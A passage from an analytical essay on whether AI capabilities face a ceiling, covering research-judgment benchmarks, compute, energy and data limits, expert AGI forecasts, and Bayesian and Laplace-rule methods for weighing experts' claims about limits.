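*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) makes a similar criticism from cognitive science. It argues that one part of human intelligence, "the ability to learn as humans do", is still out of reach. A child learns by watching and by trying things, and switches between them without a teacher's instructions. Engineers usually train a language model and then release it with its internal connections fixed. The model can use what a person tells it during a conversation, but lasting improvement mostly requires engineers to train it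 again. The paper proposes an architecture with one system for learning by observation, another for learning by action, and a third that decides when to use each.

Models already work around this gap by keeping notes and searching their own files, but an employee who never learned from last month's work would be a poor one, and notes may not make up for that. Models also keep getting better at carrying out tasks, not only at writing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on a newer version of OSWorld, the test of ordinary computer tasks, in about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent in about 75 minutes. The critics are offering a replacement for the missing part, so even if they are right about language models, they give no reason to expect AI as a whole to stop at the same level.

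### Can AI judge what research is worth doing?

Some people place the limit at research judgment, or "taste", which means knowing which experiment to run and which result matters. Judgment is a natural candidate because it is hard to write down and slow to check. Three tests in 2026 gave different results.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each problem among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

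Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, instead showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals after discussing their disagreements, and the test included only the judgments they felt strongly about. Guessing would match those judgments half the time. Claude Fable 5 matched them 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. With only 92 pairs, the model's figure could easily be off by five points either way, which is not enough to close the gap.

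Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and graphic design, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that benchmark scores keep rising faster than AI's economic impact, partly because benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade. In October the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent of the available marks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six recent models Epoch AI tested in November met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82.

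| Test | What AI had to do | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Choose experiments and interpret them | Best of 24 experts on each problem | Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing |
| Baig and colleagues | Pick the better of two research proposals | Researchers agree 77% of the time | Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time |
| Hong | Complete an organization's own work tasks | Standard for employees | No model met it on any task |

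These results can all be true. TasteVal's problems have measurable outcomes, which a model can learn from quickly. A proposal's worth can't be measured this way, at least for years, so the second test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Epoch AI's tasks require many skills at once, and one serious flaw can make a report fail. Models in its November test reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests they would struggle to correct themselves.

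If the two rounds of Epoch AI's test are comparable, the best score rose from 65 to 82 percent within weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a nearby ceiling. But the last few faults may take the longest to remove. An average score is also a poor guide to when a manager would accept the work without checking it, which is what matters for replacing an employee.

### Will energy, chips or data run out?

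Companies have improved AI largely by using more computing power, which can't keep growing forever. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024) estimates how large a single training run could get by 2030, given limits on electricity, chip production, data and the time signals take to cross a network of chips. It concludes that a run using about 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's is probably feasible, with electricity and chips the tightest limits.

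An estimate for 2030 limits how fast computing power can grow but doesn't set a final ceiling. If electricity becomes the bottleneck, computing power can still grow as fast as people build power stations and grid connections, though this would be much slower than its recent growth. The bottleneck also varies by country. According to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

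Chips have a firmer limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) added up the least energy that a conventional silicon chip must use in switching transistors, moving signals along wires and leaking current. They estimated that such chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as those of the time. Efficiency has recently improved by about 40 percent a year, and at that pace chips would reach the limit in roughly 2039. The estimate could be several times too high or too low, and it applies to only one kind of chip.

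AI could keep improving with a fixed supply of chips, because better software lets the same chips do more. If the computation needed for a given task falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, three years of progress have the same effect as 64 times as much hardware. That progress would probably slow if hardware stopped growing, since researchers need computing power to test new methods.

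The third worry is running out of data. In the 2024 version of *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that models read) of usable public human text. They expected training runs to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if the trend continued. Van Rooij and colleagues see the shortage of good data as a sign that their theorem describes reality.

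Developers have since relied more on training by trial and error, in which a model attempts problems and a program marks the answers. A proof checker or a set of software tests can mark as many attempts as a company can afford to run, so the supply of text matters less in mathematics and programming. It may matter more in work such as management or teaching, where no program can mark the answers. A data limit would then make AI's abilities uneven, far ahead of people in some subjects and behind in others. The differences among the three tests of research judgment already look a little like this.

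### What the other 20 percent can mean

In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both answered 80 percent.

The institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. The definition uses professionals' performance in 2025, so it doesn't count later improvements from better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore accept that AGI in this sense will arrive and still hold that AI will not far outperform people who use AI.

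Assuming the event happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that it happens by 2100 gives unconditional chances of roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. These figures are approximate because the medians of many people's probabilities need not combine the way one person's probabilities do.

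It would be a mistake to read the remaining 20 percent as the chance of a ceiling on AI's abilities. Several other outcomes would also make the answer "no":

- AI does most of the work well, but one occupation holds out, perhaps because clients or judges insist on a person.
- AI can do all the work but costs more than five times as much as people do.
- Governments ban such systems, or companies build them and never sell them.
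- A war or another catastrophe stops the research, or ends the panel.
- AI meets the definition and panelists still disagree about whether it does.
- Progress continues but takes until after 2100.

Only some versions of the first two involve a limit on what AI can do. The third, fourth and fifth involve none, and the last involves only slowness. An expert could give the same 80 percent whether they put the chance of a lasting technical ceiling at 15 percent or 2 percent. The experts were also forecasting what a panel of other experts would say, so the 80 percent includes some chance that the panel declares AGI too early.

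## How much should the record lower confidence in a ceiling?

Experts have been wrong about limits before, but that fact alone doesn't tell us how much to doubt an expert who says AI will never pass a certain level. Someone who was 90 percent confident in the claim might drop to 80 percent or to 30. Probability theory can help them work out how far to drop if they are willing to roughly estimate a few quantities.

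### Weighing an expert's claim

Let R mean that the ceiling is real, so nobody passes the stated level by the stated date. Let E mean that an expert asserts the ceiling. Bayes' rule, written in odds, is

P(R | E) / P(not R | E) = [P(R) / P(not R)] × [P(E | R) / P(E | not R)]

where the upright bar means "given". The left side is the odds that the ceiling is real once the expert has spoken. The first bracket is the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone heard the expert. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often experts assert a ceiling when there is one with how often they assert it when there isn't.

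Suppose, using invented numbers, that 25 of 100 proposed limits are real, so the prior odds are 1 to 3, a probability of 25 percent. Experts assert 20 of the 25 real limits (80 percent) and 30 of the 75 false ones (40 percent), which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. They are right about 20 of the 50 limits they assert, so their assertion raises the odds that a limit is real to 2 to 3, a probability of 40 percent. If they had asserted 80 percent of both groups, the ratio would be 1 and they would be right about 20 of 80, so their assertion would leave the probability at 25 percent.

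The table shows the probability that a ceiling is real after an expert asserts it, for several starting points and ratios.

| Prior probability | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 5 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 36% | 53% |
| 25% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 63% | 77% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| 75% | 60% | 75% | 86% | 94% | 97% |

Anyone who goes from 25 to 90 percent confidence in a ceiling on one expert's word has in effect used a likelihood ratio of 27. If the record supports a ratio of only 2, that person's confidence should be 40 percent. If it supports a ratio of 1, the expert's word adds nothing and confidence should stay at 25 percent.

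Luu has criticized AI forecasts in which a confident probability rests on an invented input, calling the result "just window dressing". The same criticism would apply to quoting a figure from this table as a finding. The calculation is still useful because anyone who claims 90 percent confidence now has to defend a ratio that others can dispute.

### What ratio does the record support?

How often the ceilings experts assert prove real doesn't determine the likelihood ratio. If 40 percent prove real, the experts' assertions may have doubled the odds from a starting probability of 25 percent. But if 40 percent of all proposed ceilings are real, the assertions added no information.

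The closest thing to a measurement is Wise's finding that American predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. Suppose forecasters made 100 predictions of each kind about similar questions, and half of each came true. The status quo would have lasted in the 50 cases where they correctly predicted no change and the 50 where they wrongly predicted change, or half of all 200 cases. It would also have lasted in half of the cases where they predicted no change, so the ratio of the two rates is 1. Wise found that fewer than half of all the predictions came true. If 45 in each hundred had come true, the status quo would still have lasted in half of all cases, but in only 45 percent of those where forecasters predicted it, so a prediction of no change would have been slight evidence against it.

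That reasoning is too simple because it treats every wrong prediction of change as a case where nothing changed. For example, a person who wrongly expected autogiros to carry commuters may have missed the rise of the car. A prediction of no change also isn't always a claim about a ceiling. Wise's finding is therefore only a reason to suspect that the ratio is not far from 1.

The ratio must also vary with the expert's grounds for claiming a limit. For decades, demographers kept publishing limits slightly above the life expectancy record at the time, and the record kept rising. People who would publish such a limit whether or not one existed have a ratio near 1, however much they know about mortality. Physicists who reject perpetual motion machines have a very large ratio, because they accept most new engines and reject only those that would have to create energy, and none of those rejections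 has been overturned.

More experts help only if they reached their views at least partly on their own. The philosopher Alvin Goldman works through the mathematics in *Experts* (2001). If a follower believes whatever a guru believes, the follower's agreement is equally likely whether the guru is right or wrong, so it leaves the odds unchanged. In the example above, two independent experts with a ratio of 2 each would raise the odds from 1:3 to 4:3, or 57 percent. If the second expert merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 40 percent. Goldman allows for cases in between, such as an expert who hears a colleague's reasons, looks for flaws the colleague never considered, and agrees after finding none. Ten critics of AI who all cite the same argument, or ten enthusiasts who all extend the same chart, may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

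### Counting the old limits

A simpler method ignores the experts and counts how many old limits survived. The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century, gives the probability that the next trial will succeed after s successes in n trials:

P = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

If none of the ten old limits on a list has survived, the chance that the next one will hold is 1 in 12, or about 8 percent. This estimate assumes that every limit has the same unknown chance of holding and that, before the first result, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. These assumptions have the same effect as adding two imaginary limits to the list, one that held and one that failed.

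A figure of 8 percent would be a good reason to dismiss almost any ceiling on AI, but the figure depends heavily on which limits go on the list. Muehlhauser's evaluation of Kahn and Wiener's book quotes a seldom-mentioned table of ten "radical possibilities", including antigravity and interstellar travel. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they did not believe any would occur by 2000, "or perhaps ever", and none had by then. The next table applies Laplace's rule to that list and to three others.

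| List | Limits that held | Chance that the next holds |
|---|---|---|
| Ten famous broken limits | 0 of 10 | 8% |
| Limits in the century-old texts by Watkins, Haldane, Birkenhead and Betts, without the mixed case | 2 of 8 | 30% |
| Limits outside AI, sorted above by their grounds | 6 of 14 | 44% |
| Kahn and Wiener's radical possibilities, checked in 2000 | 10 of 10 | 92% |

The second and third lists share a few cases, and none of the four is a random sample. Much of the difference between them comes from how far each forecaster set the limit from what people could already do. Dublin's limit on life expectancy was only about eight years above the American figure of the time. Kahn and Wiener looked only 33 years ahead and ruled out things that nobody had any idea how to do. Most ceilings now proposed for AI are close to what trained humans or current systems can do, so they resemble Dublin's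 limit more than a prediction that antigravity won't be achieved.

Old limits are also not independent trials. If ten demographers set their limits just above the same rising line, one steady trend breaks all ten. Counting them as two trials gives a new limit a 1 in 4 chance of surviving, and counting them as one gives it a 1 in 3 chance. Similarly, the critics who said computers would never handle speech, handwriting or translation were all wrong for much the same reason, which is that neural networks improved greatly with more data and computing power.

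Writers also mention limits that failed more often than limits that held. Suppose that half of 100 limits failed, and that later writers mention one in five of the failures but only one in fifty of the limits that held. A collector would find ten that failed and one that held. Laplace's rule would then give the next limit a 2 in 13 chance of holding, or about 15 percent, when the true figure is 50 percent. One commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* warned that unsystematic collecting can end up with only the people who were right or spectacularly wrong. Quartz, in a list of famous predictions that failed, concludes that expert failure "is not random noise" and that experts usually get the direction of change right but the pace and the uses wrong. Even if this is true, a list of failures can't establish it, because it leaves out the experts who also got the pace and the uses right.

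Limits that still stand are also hard to count, since nobody knows yet whether they will hold. Suppose the person with ten broken limits also knew of five unbroken ones. Leaving them out gives 8 percent. Counting them as successes gives 6 in 17, or 35 percent, which is too high because some of them will fail later. It is better to ask whether each limit lasted twenty years, because the answer is known for every limit published more than twenty years ago. Newer limits can be added once they reach that age.

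The same rule can be applied to years instead of claims. If something has not happened for N years, its chance of happening next year is 1 in N + 2, and there is an even chance that it will happen within the next N + 1 years. The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining perpetual motion machines in 1775, 251 years ago. By the rule, there is a 1 in 253 chance that someone will build one next year and an even chance that someone will by about 2278, odds that physicists would reject.

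Laplace knew about this weakness. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902), the English translation of his 1814 book, he calculated from five thousand years of sunrises that the odds of another one tomorrow were 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. The count is a fallback for people who don't know the cause. Nobody understands the causes of most AI ceilings well enough to do without a count, but a good causal argument should carry far more weight than any list of past failures.

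### Is AI like anything in the past?

AI may resemble no earlier technology, in which case none of these lists applies to it. The evidence partly supports this objection, because success rates vary widely between groups of forecasts. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* found wide differences between fields within a single list. Using one scoring rule, Mullins found that 16 percent of the forecasts in Gordon and Helmer's 1964 report succeeded, compared with 68 percent of those in a NASA report on space. Kay argued in 1998 that one extraordinary industry, electronics, had misled people into exaggerating how fast the rest of the world was changing. AI belongs to that industry, but many of the things people expect from it, such as new drugs and cheap energy, do not.

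Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, faced the same difficulty when it estimated the chance that someone would develop AGI by 2036. Its *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* starts from four reference classes, some chosen because they suggest high probabilities and others because they suggest low ones. One is ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to develop. The central estimate was about 8 percent, but other choices that seemed plausible gave anything from 1 to 18 percent. A person judging a ceiling can also use several reference classes. If three reasonable classes put the chance that the ceiling will hold at 10, 30 and 45 percent, the starting point should be that whole range, and 90 percent confidence would require a strong argument about AI itself.

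If AI belongs to no reference class, then neither the predicted ceilings that other technologies broke nor those that held, such as the speed of airliners, are evidence about a ceiling on AI. That leaves both the person proposing a ceiling and the person doubting it without grounds for near-certainty.

### What if the trend in computing flattens?

Much of AI's progress has come from rapid growth in computing power, which may slow down. Other long trends have broken, including growth in processor clock speeds and energy use per person. This is a good reason to raise the prior probability of a ceiling with a date, such as the claim that AI won't have a certain ability within ten years. Suppose the ability needs ten more doublings of effective computing power, which combines hardware and better software. If each doubling takes six months, the ability arrives in five years and the claim is wrong,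 but if each takes two years, it arrives in twenty and the claim is right.

If an ability takes ten doublings to reach, a claim that AI will never have it fails whether growth is fast or slow. Slower growth makes a permanent ceiling more likely only if growth stops altogether before the tenth doubling and nobody finds a way to get the same ability with fewer resources. Coefficient Giving's estimated probability of AGI rises when it accounts for how quickly research inputs are growing, so a slowdown would lower the estimate, but not to zero.

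### Can a proof be wrong about AI?

Failed forecasts don't weaken a proof. Even if every demographer since 1920 had been wrong, it would still be impossible to square the circle with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. The record can lower confidence in a proven ceiling only by raising the chance that someone has made a mistake or applied the proof to the wrong thing.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out how to allow for this chance. They were writing about catastrophes that scientific reports describe as nearly impossible, but the reasoning carries over. Let X mean that someone passes the limit, and A that the argument for the limit is sound:

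P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

An argument that a limit is impossible to pass shows only that the chance of passing it is zero if the argument is sound, or P(X | A) = 0. The argument could still be flawed, and the limit could then be passed. In the paper's example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the chance of a flaw in the report is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

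Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds, which makes them easier to estimate. The theory may be inadequate, the model that applies the theory to the case may be inadequate, or the calculation may contain a slip. The chance that the argument is sound is the product

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculation)

Ordinary mistakes appear to be common in published research. One study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results it sampled from Nature and the British Medical Journal, though most were rounding or copying mistakes.

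Bickerton's argument against moon rockets had a sound theory and correct arithmetic but the wrong model of a rocket. The argument by van Rooij and colleagues that nobody can build human-like AI by machine learning seems to have the same weak point, since it treats human behavior like data from an arbitrary source. Suppose a generous reader gives the theory and the calculation each a 99 percent chance of being right, and the model 50 percent. The argument then has about a 49 percent chance of being sound. If the chance that someone builds such an AI is 60 percent when the argument fails, the overall chance that someone builds it is about 31 percent, though the paper calls this impossible in practice.

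A second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions can reduce this doubt considerably. If each of two independent arguments has a 20 percent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 4 percent. Conservation of energy has this kind of support, because physicists found separate reasons to believe it in mechanics, heat and electricity.

### The same discount for arrival claims

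Ord and colleagues point out that doubt about an argument lowers very high probabilities just as it raises very low ones. Confident claims that AI will reach some level by a certain year therefore call for the same doubt as claims about ceilings.

Tetlock's early study of political forecasting measured both kinds of overconfidence in the same people. It collected 82,361 probability estimates over twenty years, according to David Epstein's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). Events that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened 15 percent of the time. Events they called sure things failed to happen more than a quarter of the time (about 27 percent, according to a review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*). Most of the questions were about politics and economics, so the exact figures won't carry over to AI. Kahn and Wiener did worse with technology, where fewer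 than half of the innovations they thought almost certain arrived on time.

Bayes' rule works the same way when R means that the ability arrives by the stated date. A company leader who would announce next year's breakthrough whether or not one was coming has a ratio of 1. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug company sponsors. Companies may sponsor the more promising drugs, which would explain part of the gap. Still, good news from a source that gives it 95 percent of the time is weak evidence. If half of all the drugs work, even a company that never reports bad news about a working drug must report good news about 90 percent of the others. Its ratio is at most 1 divided by 0.9, or 1.11. The same limit applies to a critic who finds a ceiling in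 nearly every subject.

Counting years is no more neutral for arrival than it is for ceilings. A LessWrong post from about 2022, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, starts the clock in 1956 and finds 66 years without AGI. By the rule, the chance for the next year was 1 in 68, and there was an even chance of success within 67 years. The post then shows why this is too high. Applied in 1956, the rule would have given AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of trying. It suggests adding a number M to the bottom of the fraction, chosen to make the first year's chance reasonable:

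P = 1 / (N + M + 2)

The formula's answer depends almost entirely on what the forecaster assumed at the start. If the chance in 1956 was really 1 in 300, M is 298, and after 66 years without success the chance for the next year is 1 in 366 instead of 1 in 68. A reader of the post noted that the formula also errs in the opposite direction, because it treats every year alike, although technology improves and later years should have better chances.

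For any single date, the two discounts have opposite effects. Doubting that AI will stay below some level until 2040 raises the estimated chance that it passes that level by then, and doubting a prediction that it will pass lowers the same estimate. Someone who applies only one of these discounts is moving toward the answer they prefer. But applying both doesn't leave everyone at 50 percent, because confident arrival claims have usually failed by being too early, while confident ceilings have usually failed by saying "never" or by setting the level just above current performance. A person can consistently doubt both that AI will do all office work by 2028 and that it will never do so.

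### Tests for a ceiling claim

These considerations suggest six things to establish before giving a ceiling claim a probability.

| Test | Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Does it rest on a proof or physical law, limited resources, a present method, or the best performance so far? | The likelihood ratio depends mostly on this. |
| Date | By when will AI still not have passed the level? | Without a date, the claim can fail but never succeed. |
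| Level | What score, on what measure, counts as passing? | People otherwise argue about whether AI has passed it. |
| Scope | Does it cover one method or every possible machine? | Critics of AI have often been right about a method and wrong about all machines. |
| Capability or use | Does it concern what AI can do, or how widely and cheaply people will use it? | Evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. |
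| Refutation | What result would make its author give it up? | If no result could count against it, none can count for it. |

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Their prediction is a good test case because it is specific and AI has recently come close to matching trained people.

The case for this ceiling on forecasting is partly strong and partly weak. Some forecasting error is certainly unavoidable, but the evidence that trained people are already near the minimum is mostly how well the best people have done so far. Claims based on that kind of evidence did badly in demography. The claim's scope is easier to defend. Unpredictable events are unpredictable for every machine, so a claim about all AI is reasonable here, as it wasn't for Dreyfus, whose evidence came from the programs of 1965. The prediction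 is also clearly about capability, since it would be true or false even if no government ever used an AI forecast.

The prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at geopolitical forecasting has no date and no number for "meaningfully", so anyone who wants to score it has to supply both. One version would be that by the end of 2030, no AI system will have a Brier score at least 10 percent lower than a trained human team's on the same questions. If the team scores 0.10, an AI would need 0.09 or lower to prove it wrong. A gap that small is hard to detect. If the difference in scores typically varies by about 0.1 from one question to the next, a test needs around 400 independent questions before a gap of 0.01 is twice its standard error. Questions about the same war or election are not independent, so a real test would need more.

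The refutation is clear only if the human team is limited to the "simple automated tools" in the original wording and the AI has no market prices to copy.

Other abilities suggest different probabilities for the dated version, in which the ceiling holds until the end of 2030. AI went far past people at chess soon after matching them. It has transcribed clear speech about as well as people for years, with little room to do better, because most clear recordings have one right answer that people nearly always hear. The two sides disagree about whether forecasting resembles chess or transcription, so even odds are a reasonable place to start. If Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about unavoidable error deserves a likelihood ratio of 2, the probability rises to 67 percent. Reaching 90 percent would take a ratio of 9, and justifying that ratio would require separate evidence of how much of the human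 error on these questions is unavoidable.
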